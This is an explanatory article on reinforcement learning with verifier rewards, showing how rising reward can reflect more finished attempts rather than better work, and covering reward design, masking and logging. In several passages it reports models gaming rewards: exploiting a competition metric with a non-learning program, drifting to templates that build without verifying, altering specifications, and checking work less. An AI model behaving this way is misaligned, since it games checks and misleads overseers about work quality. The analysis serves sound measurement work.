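# Telling better work from more finished work in reinforcement learning with verifier rewards

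## How reward can rise without better work

Reinforcement learning with verifier rewards further trains a language model that can already write text and code. The model works on a task, an automatic checker called a verifier turns the result into a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The verifier can be a set of tests for a program, a proof checker, a comparison with a known answer, or a second model that grades the work. Most papers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as training against automatically checkable signals instead of a model of human preferences. It suits mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check whether an answer is right. Even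 there, successes can be rare and the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Attempts, budgets and submissions

An attempt, which many papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete run of the model on one task. The model ends an attempt by submitting a piece of work, called the artifact, for grading. The artifact may be an answer, a code patch, a proof, a report or a file of predictions. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent whose artifact is a patch that should repair a fault in a software project. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the task's tests and 0 if it fails. For the mathematics problems in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple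 rule compares it with the right answer.

Every attempt has a budget, a limit on turns, time or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). The terminal agents in *CoTrace* (2026) had 16,384 tokens and 40 steps. DeepSeek-AI allowed 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 training steps of one run and 65,536 after that. If the budget runs out before the model submits, the attempt is truncated and usually earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with the models they started from and found this to be the common rule, although two of the training recipes penalized truncation more heavily, scoring a truncated answer at −2.

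Papers mostly report results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task passes. When the reward is 1 or 0, pass@1 is the mean reward on the evaluation's tasks under its budget.

### The reward as a product

Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and an attempt without a submission earns 0 as well. Reward then requires two things: the model has to submit, and the submission has to pass. Over many attempts,

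mean reward = submission rate × correctness once submitted.

The submission rate is the share of attempts that end in a gradable submission. Correctness once submitted is the share of those submissions that the verifier passes. The identity is exact as long as attempts are counted consistently, and Yang uses the same one but calls the two rates "finishing" and "reliability". Some verifiers, for instance, give credit to a truncated answer if the correct result appears in a box before the cutoff. Such an answer has to count as a submission, or the two sides will not match.

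Partial credit leaves the product intact: correctness once submitted becomes the mean score of the submissions. A penalty for not submitting does more. Write s for the submission rate, m for the mean score of a submission and d for the penalty. Then

mean reward = s × m − (1 − s) × d = s × (m + d) − d.

One more submission of average quality now adds m + d to the total instead of m, so finishing more attempts raises the average more than before. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a reward of this kind for programs with machine-checkable proofs. An honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1, a complete one between 2 and 3, and an attempt that never submits gets −1.5. They include the penalty with good reason, because without it a model whose attempts mostly score near zero may settle on submitting nothing. But anyone who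 uses the average reward of such a run to measure quality has to remove the penalty first.

### One group of eight attempts

People monitor the average reward on a chart, but the model changes through comparisons between attempts. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, 64 in that paper and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives some questions more weight than others for no good reason, and uses the plain difference,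 as the example here does.

For example, a model might make eight attempts at one task, of which five run out of budget, two submit a wrong artifact and one submits a correct one. The correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean reward is 0.125.

| How the attempt ended | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Submitted, wrong | 2 | 0 | −0.125 |
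| Submitted, right | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |

With this kind of reward, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The right attempt's reasoning, edits and final submit command all receive +0.875. The three attempts that submitted have a mean advantage of about +0.21, and the five truncated ones have −0.125, so on balance the update makes submitting more likely. It also favours right submissions over wrong ones. Training therefore pushes on both factors of the product, and which one moves further has to be measured. The update cannot distinguish a wrong submission from a truncated attempt, or an unfinished patch that needed one more line from one that was hopeless.

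Across many tasks, training probably strengthens the tendency to submit faster than it strengthens other behaviour, because every rewarded attempt contains a submission, while correct repairs have little in common from one project to another. Yang argues similarly that, under tight budgets, the first difference a comparison within the group can detect is whether an attempt finished, since unfinished work scores zero whatever it contains.

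If all eight attempts run out of tokens, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *CoTrace* describes runs in which this happened on every task. The submission rate stayed at 0 because the prompt never told the model how to submit, though the failure at first looked like a limit of the model's ability. Raising the token budget cut the share of truncated attempts from 0.88 to 0.00 but still produced no submissions. Reward became non-zero after the developers fixed the prompt and pointed the model at the right working directory, so the earlier mean reward of zero was not evidence about whether the model could do the tasks.

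If a correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong submission or no submission earns 0, a submission with probability p of being right earns p on average, so submitting raises the expected reward whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about question-answering tests, where a guess always beats "I don't know" under right-or-wrong grading. They propose penalizing each error by t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. A required confidence of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a required confidence of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. They list SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

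This argument compares submitting with running out of turns, so it doesn't show that submitting early beats working longer. If a model has turns left and could raise p by testing its patch, it gives up expected reward by submitting the patch untested. On the last turn, it loses nothing by submitting whatever it has.

### An invented training run

Reward can rise without better work simply because something in training has broken. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The same mismatch can occur without such a breakdown, as in the case below, where the verifier is always correct and there is no reward hacking.

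In this invented example, a developer runs five attempts at each of 200 tasks, first with the earlier model (before reinforcement learning) and then with the trained model. An attempt that passes earns 1, and any other attempt earns 0.

| Invented example | Earlier model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Submissions | 500 | 850 |
| Submissions that pass | 250 | 408 |
| Submission rate | 50% | 85% |
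| Correctness once submitted | 50% | 48% |
| Mean reward | 0.250 | 0.408 |

Mean reward rises by 0.158, an increase of 63%, entirely because the trained model makes 350 more submissions. Its submissions are no more likely to be right than the earlier model's, but on a chart of mean reward this would look like a very good run.

The table shows little more than that the work was no better on average. The two-point drop is too small to show that the work got worse, since its standard error is about 2.8 points even if all the attempts are treated as independent. The two sets of submissions also contain different mixes of tasks. The trained model may now be finishing hard tasks on which the earlier model always ran out of budget, which would lower its average. Yang found this effect in real models, where it can hide an improvement on the problems that both models finish. Dividing the 0.158 exactly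 between the two factors takes a further calculation.

### What depends on the difference

A higher score can be mistaken for greater ability when a model has only become more likely to finish within its token budget. In Yang's comparison, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score at budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out. Yang then picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 0.68 on these problems and the starting models 0.44. With 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 0.80, showing that much of what they had lacked was room to finish. On problems picked at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.65, and more room raised the starting models from 0.38 to 0.59, closing most of the gap.

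A related pattern appears on factual questions, which a model can leave blank. Tu and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained by reinforcement learning. The number of unanswered items fell from 480 to 81. Accuracy on the items both models answered rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so part of the gain was real, but accuracy on the newly answered items was modest. In a comparison of 14-billion-parameter models, unanswered items fell from 1,136 to 103, while accuracy on the items both answered fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause, since a model of the same size trained to imitate worked solutions left 102 items blank and scored 10.5%.

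Token budgets can also distort comparisons between training methods, because methods differ in how long they teach a model to write. Three of Yang's twenty trained models scored below their own starting models on physics problems at 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer budgets used in their training. A ranking at 16,000 tokens would have placed them lower because they needed more tokens. Training reward is an unreliable basis for ranking even apart from budgets. When Tang and colleagues gave their model near-answer hints during training, its success rate in training went up, but without the hints it averaged 32.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for plain GRPO.

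The person who receives the work can easily notice a truncated attempt, because nothing arrives, but a wrong submission looks like finished work. In the invented example, a reviewer has to find 250 wrong artifacts from the earlier model and 442 from the trained one. The reviewer also can't assume that a model that finishes more often has checked more. Tang and colleagues found that their model ran fewer verification tests later in training, although it had a testing tool and reminders to use it.

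Finishing more often is still useful. A user with a deadline and a fixed budget gets 408 working artifacts from the trained model and 250 from the earlier one, and may reasonably not care whether the gain came from finishing more attempts or from getting more of the finished ones right. Finishing can also save good work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), about a fifth of early attempts ran out of budget, and roughly a quarter of those had already fixed the fault. Finishing is also partly a matter of ability. Yang grants that committing to the right approach is a skill, and in a small training run of his own, the trained model used about half as many words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", per solution. He also examined sixteen cases where the starting model nearly always finished, which left little room for gains from finishing, and correctness among finished physics answers rose in all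 of them. Tu and colleagues criticize how the gains are measured, but they also hold that the training works.

In the invented example, whether the trained model is the better one to use depends on how much harm a wrong artifact does. Suppose a right artifact is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −w. The earlier model is then worth 250 − 250w and the trained model 408 − 442w, so the trained model is better if w is below about 0.82. That condition easily holds if the user has good tests and can throw away a bad patch in seconds. It may not hold if a bad patch takes up an afternoon of an engineer's time or reaches customers.

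## Choosing what the reward pays for

Before training starts, the developer must decide what reward to give an attempt that ends without a correct submission. If the reward is always zero, a weak model may make thousands of attempts without receiving any reward, and learn nothing. If some reward is also given for progress towards a submission, the model can learn from it, but the average reward may then depend mostly on how many attempts finish.

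In machine-learning engineering tasks, the model has to write a program that loads a dataset, trains a predictor and saves its predictions in an exact format, and a mistake at any step leaves nothing to grade. In a student project at Stanford, a small coding model called Qwen2.5-Coder produced a valid file of predictions in only 2 of 128 attempts before training. At that rate, about 88% of groups of eight attempts contain no valid file. If every invalid attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from those groups.

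A developer can give no reward for unfinished work, or reward the stages that an attempt reaches. The developer can also penalize attempts that never submit, or leave truncated attempts out of the update. Many runs combine several of these choices.

### Paying nothing for unfinished work

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to repair software under a strict version of the zero rule. The model had to end each attempt with one exact submission command. In the first runs, an attempt earned 0, regardless of the state of the code, if the model never gave that command, ran out of turns or tokens, repeated a tool call, or wrote one in the wrong format.

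They had reason to be strict about format, because the software that connects a model to its tools often responds to a malformed command by guessing the intended one or sending back a hint. If the attempt later passes the tests, GRPO gives the malformed command the same positive advantage as everything else in the attempt, so the model learns to write more malformed commands. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns and ran them through four public training frameworks. Each framework executed a command for more than half of the turns tested on it. One turn gave two values for the same parameter, and when a parser kept the second value, the command deleted a build folder instead of listing the files.

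They compared the rules on 160 tasks that their 4-billion-parameter model could already solve at least once in four attempts. A public recipe without the rules collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. With the rules, reward climbed to a plateau of 74.5%, then began to collapse at the 42nd pass, when format errors appeared. Adding a check on the model's raw text kept reward stable at around 80%, and repairs to the training software raised it to 95.8%. Because the rules combine a required explicit submission with several format requirements, the comparison doesn't show how much the submission rule contributed by itself. In a second public recipe, reward fell to 36.2% in one update as the submission rate dropped from 96% to 61%, then recovered within two updates. Changes in how often the model finishes can therefore lower mean reward as well as raise it.

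In later runs they separated bad form from unfinished work. A malformed tool call, a wrong submission command or a single response that breaks off midway earns −1, while an attempt that uses up its turns or its total tokens still earns 0. They argue that an attempt that runs out of turns made a genuine effort, and that a further penalty would discourage exploration. Write i for the share of attempts that earn −1, with s and m as before. Then

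mean reward = s × m − i.

A model that breaks the format in 10% of its attempts can therefore gain 0.10 in mean reward by formatting its commands correctly, even if none of those attempts passes a test.

Their evaluation is more lenient than their training because it runs the tests on whatever code an attempt leaves behind, even if the model never submitted it. The smaller model's rise from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, therefore can't come from learning the submission command. It may still come partly from completing more repairs within the 100-turn limit. *SWE-Master* applies some of this leniency in training by giving partial reward when the code left by a truncated attempt passes the tests.

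### Paying for the stages an attempt reaches

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, designed a reward for models that rarely produce a valid file of predictions. (A different Yang wrote the comparison of twenty models.) They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Valid predictions earn the competition grader's score, usually between −1 and 1. A program that fails outright earns −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as loading the data or training the predictor.

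A second copy of the original model, which is not trained further, inserts print statements into the program. The program is then run, and the number of expected messages in its output shows how far it got. If the model in training wrote the print statements itself, it could earn credit by printing "loaded data" without loading any data.

The paper's case for stage credit rests on what happened without it. One task was to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, and most attempts to do this properly failed too early to earn any reward. The model settled on a program that used no machine learning. The program implemented the competition's similarity measure and searched the test text for the phrase that scored best.

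Their training setup also unintentionally rewarded speed. Many programs run in parallel and the update uses results as they arrive, so a program that takes one second contributes ten times as many updates as an equally likely program that takes ten. On a task about requests for free pizza, the model gradually shifted to a predictor that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower ones did better. Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels the advantage of fast programs. With both changes, the best of the trained model's 128 final attempts scored 0.663 on this task, averaged over three runs.

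The numbers in such a reward need checking against the scores a task produces. For tasks where a lower score is better, Yang and colleagues flip the score's sign. On one such task, about people's preferences between chatbots, the same small model without training averaged 11.48. A submission of that quality would earn −11.48, less than the −10 for a program that fails outright. Training still brought the score down to 1.081, but a weaker model could have learned to avoid submitting.

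The student project trained a model with GRPO and the same reward on the pizza task, where a program predicts which requests succeeded. A program that makes the same prediction for every request is valid and scores 0.50. After supervised fine-tuning and 100 reinforcement learning updates, all 128 attempts in the final batch were valid, compared with 2 of 128 from the untrained model. Part of that rise may come from the fine-tuning. The score settled at 0.629. The trained model converged on one template, which turns each request into weighted word counts and feeds them to logistic regression, a simple standard predictor.

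The arithmetic of the reward explains part of this. In an invented group of eight attempts, four are invalid but completed five stages and earn −9.5, two make a constant prediction and earn 0.50, and two use the template and earn 0.63. The mean is −4.47 and the standard deviation is 5.03. The first row of the table gives the advantages after division by the standard deviation, as in the original version of GRPO, and the other rows show how they change as the invalid attempts disappear.

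| Invented group of eight | Invalid (−9.5) | Constant prediction (0.50) | Template (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 invalid, 2 constant, 2 template | −1.00 | +0.987 | +1.013 |
| 1 invalid, 3 constant, 4 template | −2.65 | +0.356 | +0.395 |
| 0 invalid, 4 constant, 4 template | – | −1.00 | +1.00 |

In the first group, the update encourages a useless constant prediction almost as strongly as the template, a real predictor. This is because the constant prediction's reward of 0.50 is 10 points above failure and only 0.13 below the template's 0.63. One invalid attempt in eight is enough to cause this, and the update discourages constant predictions only when the whole group is valid. Using the plain difference from the mean doesn't help, because the gap between the constant prediction and the template is still about one seventy-seventh of the gap between failure and the constant prediction.

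This can't be the whole explanation. Only 1,205 of the 12,800 attempts in the full run were invalid, which would fill fewer than ten of the 100 batches. For much of the run, most groups probably had no invalid attempts, and the update could have favoured better predictors if the model had produced any. By the end, the model had learned to finish, but it was producing near-copies of one program with the same score. When all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, so there was too little variety left for the update to improve the model.

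The project also tried replay, which mixes earlier valid submissions into later updates so that the model doesn't lose rare successes. One replay run, whose filter let constant predictions through, had a reported score of 0.567 at step 1. Two runs that excluded constant predictions had reported scores of 0.629 and 0.630, at steps 85 and 100. The project attributes the lower score to the filter, but the difference may simply reflect how long each run had trained.

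Valid programs also take longer to run than programs that crash. In a run with another small model, the share of valid submissions rose from 3.1% to 91.4%, and the average running time per attempt rose from under 3 seconds to 64 seconds. To save time, the project trained a grading model to rank solutions without running them. It picked the better of two Kaggle solutions 63% of the time, but only 52% of the time on pairs written by the model in training, which is close to guessing. Further training on 512 such pairs raised this to 69%. A grading model that can recognize good solutions in general may be of little use for choosing among the similar programs that a trained model writes.

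Stage credit distorts the reward less when it is small compared with the reward for success. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its formal specification. A program earned 1 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier also earned 0. On tasks outside the training set, mean reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over 430 updates.

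Tan warns that this curve does not by itself establish better verification. If v is the share of programs that verify and b the share that only build, mean reward is v + 0.1b. Since v + b can't exceed 1, v must be at least 0.534 for the mean to reach 0.581. More than half of the programs therefore did verify, and credit for building explains very little of the rise. The problem was that some specifications required almost nothing, while others contained a helper function that already computed the answer. Tan then removed weak specifications and let the model revise its programs over several turns using the verifier's error messages. In that setting, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

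Even a credit of 0.1 can dominate a group's advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If four of eight programs build and none verifies, the four that build get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the four had verified. But in a group with one verified program, four that only build and three that fail, the advantages are +2.62, −0.24 and −0.56, so the update discourages programs that only build. On hard tasks there may be no verified programs, and Tan found the model drifting towards templates that build without verifying.

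### Penalizing attempts that never submit

Ma and colleagues combine credit for partial work with the penalty of 1.5 described earlier. Their partial credit is unusually hard to earn without doing some of the work. To verify a program, the verifier splits the specification into separate proof obligations, such as a guarantee about the result or a check that the program never reads past the end of an array. It then reports which of them it could not prove. They sort the obligations into five categories and count, before the attempt begins, how many of each a task requires. For a category with N obligations and e failures, the share proved is r = (N − e)/N, or zero if there are more failures than obligations. The score for an incomplete proof is the weighted average

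Ω = Σ w × r / Σ w,

where w is the weight of each category. For writing code, guarantees about the result have weight 1 and array checks have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has four of the former and two of the latter, and the program fails one of each. Then Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations of its own.

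An audit can overrule the verifier. One part compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, and the other looks for instructions that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. The resulting order is:

| How the attempt ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
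| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The penalty for not submitting matters more in this scheme than under a pass-or-fail reward, because a bad submission can score below zero and, without the penalty, not submitting would safely score 0. Ma and colleagues say that not submitting ranks above any dishonest submission, but by their numbers, submitting an altered specification scores higher. This probably does little harm, because an honest submission earns at least 0 even if the program doesn't compile.

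The gaps between rewards in this table are more even than in the pizza task. Suppose four of eight attempts never submit, two submit a half-finished proof worth 0.5 and two submit a complete one worth 2.5. Their advantages are −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. The gap between not submitting and a half-finished proof is about the same as the gap between a half-finished proof and a complete one, so the update favours better work from the start.

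On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the trained model wrote a complete and honest proof for 93.5% of the code-writing tasks it had not trained on, up from 66.1% before training. A model trained in nearly the same way, but with a pass-or-fail reward, reached 71.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, because a pass-or-fail reward gives all of those attempts the same score. On an easier form of the task, where the model gets a correct program and only has to supply the proof, the two rewards led to almost the same results, 76.7% and 75.2%.

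These percentages count every task, so each is the submission rate multiplied by the share of submissions that were correct. At 93.5%, both factors must be at least that high, so rewarding the model for finishing clearly didn't fill the output with bad proofs. The earlier 66.1% is harder to interpret, because a model that rarely submitted but was usually correct when it did could have produced it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the whole scoring scheme changed at once. Part of the improvement comes from a second model that finishes proofs during an attempt. Without it, the result was 88.7%.

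A penalty can make a reward chart look much better without any change in behaviour. If every attempt without a submission in the invented training run had received a penalty of 0.5, mean reward would have risen from 0 to 0.333 instead of from 0.250 to 0.408. That rise is more than twice as large, and 0.175 of it comes from penalties that the trained model avoided.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes missing submissions when training a model to answer questions about data. The reward gives a weight of 0.40 to the share of the model's code steps that run without error, 0.35 to the quality of the final answer and 0.15 to the soundness of the written inferences, with a second language model judging the answer and the inferences. The overall benchmark score rose from 70.42 before reinforcement learning to 73.68 after it, even though the reward gives working code more weight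 than a correct answer, which could encourage tidy but useless work. With a reward for the answer alone, the score fell to 65.35. A proxy reward can evidently help even when it carries the largest weight, at least for a model that has already learned to use its tools. Jin and colleagues didn't test the penalty separately.

Some developers penalize length instead. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, gradually lowers the reward once an answer passes a soft limit set below the hard cutoff. Liu and colleagues point out that if each turn reduces the reward, an attempt that breaks off after two turns can score better than a genuine attempt that fails after a hundred. They give broken responses a reward of −1 partly to remove that incentive.

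### Leaving truncated attempts out of the update

The developer can also mask truncated attempts, which removes their tokens from the calculation of the update so that training makes them neither more nor less likely. Otherwise, a nearly finished attempt would get the same reward of 0 as a hopeless one. Jin and colleagues mask every attempt in which the model never submits or no tool call succeeds, to keep the model from learning from malformed attempts early in training.

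With masking, training can still reward attempts for finishing, depending on whether the masked attempts count towards the group's mean. The table shows both cases for the group of eight attempts from the previous section.

| How the attempt ended | No masking | Masked, still in the mean | Masked, left out of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated (5) | −0.125 | no update | no update |
| Submitted, wrong (2) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.333 |
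| Submitted, right (1) | +0.875 | +0.875 | +0.667 |
| Sum over the submissions | +0.625 | +0.625 | 0 |

If the mean includes the truncated attempts, they lower it, and the advantages of the three submissions still add up to a positive number. Masking has then removed only the direct pressure against running out of budget. A penalty for missing submissions can also still have an effect, because it lowers the mean further and raises the advantage of every attempt that did submit. If the mean excludes the truncated attempts, the submissions' advantages add up to zero, and the update compares finished work only with other finished work. Anyone who relies on masking to separate quality from finishing should check how the code computes the mean.

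Masking has two drawbacks. The model learns nothing from a group with only one submission, even a correct one, because there is no other submission to compare it with. The update also doesn't discourage running out of budget, so a model that is slowly drifting towards longer attempts can keep doing so. Masking therefore suits a model that already finishes most of the time. Jin and colleagues started with such a model. They first trained it to imitate about 42,000 examples, and then kept only tasks that it solved in 10% to 80% of its attempts.

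### The reward for an empty submission

All of these choices can be compared before training with one question: how much reward would a submission with no useful content earn? The developer writes the emptiest artifact that the rules accept, submits it and compares the result with the reward for silence and for good work. If N is the reward for no submission, E for the empty one and G for a good one, then

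share paid for finishing = (E − N)/(G − N).

| Reward scheme and empty submission | N | E | G | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza task: same prediction for every request | −9.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 99% |
| Jin and colleagues: one line of working code and a pointless claim | −0.3 to 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50–64% |
| Ma and colleagues: unchanged specification, nothing proved | −1.5 | 0 | 2 to 3 | 33–43% |
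| Tan: program that builds and proves nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues: unchanged code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The range for Jin and colleagues comes from their limits of −0.3 and 0.8 on the total reward. Under their scheme, an empty submission could earn more than the table shows, because a pointless but valid inference would add 0.15.

A high share doesn't make a reward bad. The schemes of Jin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both give a good deal of reward for finishing, and both beat rewarding success alone. The share is a guide to how far a reward chart can be relied on. On the pizza task, constant predictions could produce nearly all of a rise in mean reward, and the chart would look much the same if they were all worthless. With a share of 0%, only passing submissions receive reward, although the rise can still come from finishing more often, as in the invented run.

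The result depends on the individual task as well as the formula. The 0% for software repair assumes tests that reject bad patches, but Liu and colleagues found that nearly a third of the tasks they audited would give full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. Running an empty submission through the verifier on every task takes little time and catches the worst cases. The specification for Cowbell Packing, a task that Tan held back from training to test the model, requires only that the result not be negative, so a one-line program that sets the result to zero earns the full reward of 1.

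## Recording how each attempt ends

Checking an empty submission shows what a reward scheme could reward. During training, the developer also needs to know what it is actually rewarding, which can't be determined from the rewards alone. A reward of 0 can come from a wrong answer, an unreadable file, an exhausted token budget or a crashed server. Each has a different remedy, so the developer should log how every attempt ended.

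### The end states

| How the attempt ended | Example | Submission? | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, gradable | A patch that the tests can run on, right or wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Submitted, malformed | A file of predictions with a missing column | No | Yes |
| Ran out of tokens, turns or time | The model is still editing at the last turn | No | Yes |
| Stopped without submitting | The model writes a closing message and hands in nothing | No | Yes |
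| Infrastructure failed | The machine running the model's code crashes | No | No, unless the model caused it |

If an attempt ended because it hit a limit, the log should record which one, because a larger token budget doesn't help a model that has run out of turns. The log should also record the limits in force at the time, since some developers raise them during a run.

The record needs a separate entry for whether an attempt left anything to grade. In one set of tests in *CoTrace*, the grader took whatever changes the model had left in the project. The earlier model ended 157 of 300 attempts with an error or an exhausted budget, but only 59 of the 300 left no changes, so at least 98 of the 157 left something to grade.

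The last message is worth keeping too. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build the systems that AI development depends on. One agent had 12 hours to train a language model from scratch. After 53 minutes, it wrote a malformed tool call as plain text. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, treated this as the end of the session, and training stopped before saving anything. A developer who saw only the entry "stopped without submitting" might conclude that the agent had given up.

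Outsiders can rarely reconstruct such a log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 24 automated research systems, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What belongs in the denominator

The denominator should contain every attempt in which the model had a fair chance to submit. For example, a log of 200 attempts might contain 100 gradable submissions (50 of which pass), 20 malformed submissions, 50 attempts that ran out, 10 that stopped and 20 infrastructure failures. The table shows the correct count and three wrong ones.

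| Invented log of 200 attempts | Submission rate | Correctness once submitted | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failures left out | 55.6% | 50.0% | 0.278 |
| Malformed work also counted as submissions | 66.7% | 41.7% | 0.278 |
| Infrastructure failures kept in | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| Truncated attempts also left out | 76.9% | 50.0% | 0.385 |

Counting malformed work as submissions doesn't change mean reward, so the mistake is easy to miss. But it makes a model that has only learned the file format appear to produce better work. Leaving out truncated attempts is worse because it hides the change the developer is looking for. A developer who masks truncated attempts in the update should check that the code still counts them in the log.

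Infrastructure failures take more judgment to classify. If the model's program uses up the memory and crashes its own machine, the failure counts against the model. Whether a failure counts can also depend on what is being tested. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, agents built harnesses for other models to work in. One harness lost two runs because it sent the invalid arguments of a cut-off tool call back to the model's provider, which then rejected every later request. It was fair to count those runs against the harness, but anyone evaluating the model inside it should have excluded them.

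Longer attempts also have more time to crash, so leaving out crashed attempts may remove more of the hard tasks. Rerunning them is safer. If that isn't possible, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible mean reward. In the invented log, the mean over all 200 attempts would be 0.25 if the 20 crashed attempts had all failed and 0.35 if they had all passed. When a new version only tied with the old one, *CoTrace* accepted it only if its evaluation had no missing results or infrastructure errors. *CoTrace* also checked disk space in advance, because a full disk could make many tasks appear to fail.

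A difference in crashes between two models can look like a training gain. In the invented training run, suppose the earlier model had 100 further attempts that crashed and the developer counted them as failures. Its mean reward would fall from 0.250 to 0.227, and the apparent gain would grow from 0.158 to 0.181. Scoring crashes as 0 also harms training, because the update discourages whatever the model was doing when the machine failed.

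### What to plot beside reward

At each checkpoint, the developer should run the model on the same tasks under the same limits and plot the following beside mean reward:

- the submission rate
- the truncation rate, with separate curves for tokens, turns and time
- correctness once submitted
- attempt length, separately for attempts that submitted and attempts that ran out
- the number of checks the model ran before submitting

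Training batches are a poor substitute for fixed tasks, because many training methods keep changing the tasks to suit the model's current ability.

What counts as a check depends on the task. For code, it could be a test run after the last edit, and for a factual question, a second source for the answer. The number of checks matters because a model can learn to submit sooner by checking less, as Tang and colleagues' coding agent seems to have done. But the checks have to actually test the work. One harness in Zhou and colleagues' study had a built-in check before finishing, but it accepted false claims of success. With one of the models, this harness scored 0.072, while another agent's harness scored 0.366.

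### When truncation falls as reward rises

Qu, Li and colleagues (*LiteResearcher*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a stored collection of about 32 million web pages. A second model compared each final answer with the known answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Over 420 training steps, mean reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70, while the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from about 0.28 to 0.02. Qu and colleagues attribute both changes to the disappearance of loops, in which the model kept repeating a search or reopening a page until it ran out of tokens.

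If truncated attempts earned nothing and all other attempts gave an answer, the submission rate rose from 0.72 to 0.98, and the accuracy of submitted answers rose from 0.42/0.72, or 0.58, to 0.70/0.98, or 0.71. How much of the overall rise from 0.42 to 0.70 came from finishing more often depends on how often the model was right in the extra 26% of attempts that it now finished.

| Share of the extra finished attempts that were right | Reward added | Share of the 0.28 rise |
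|---|---|---|
| 29%, half the initial rate | 0.08 | 27% |
| 58%, the initial rate | 0.15 | 54% |
| 71%, the final rate | 0.19 | 66% |
| 100% | 0.26 | 93% |

The model probably looped more often on hard questions, so the extra attempts were probably right less often than average. The lower estimates are therefore more plausible, but the curves aren't enough to confirm them. The next section shows how to divide such a gain exactly.

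The estimate also depends on the turn limit, which the truncation curve leaves out because it covers only tokens. The first stage of training allowed 40 turns, and early attempts averaged about 30. If another 10% of early attempts ran out of turns without answering, and no later ones did, the initial submission rate would be 0.62 and initial correctness 0.68. Finishing more often would then account for 87% of the rise instead of 54%, so each limit needs its own curve.

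At training step 220, Qu and colleagues raised the limits from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens and from 40 to 60 turns. They also introduced a new mix of questions and made the model's sampling more random. If the 420 steps include step 220, the higher limits must have prevented some truncation by themselves, and the rewards at the start and end come from different questions.

A fall in mean attempt length is just as easy to misread, because it can come from fewer truncated attempts rather than more concise work. The mean fell from about 18,000 to 12,000 tokens. If each truncated attempt used the full 32,000 tokens, the attempts that finished averaged about 12,600 tokens at the start and 11,600 at the end, and about five-sixths of the fall came from the drop in truncated attempts.

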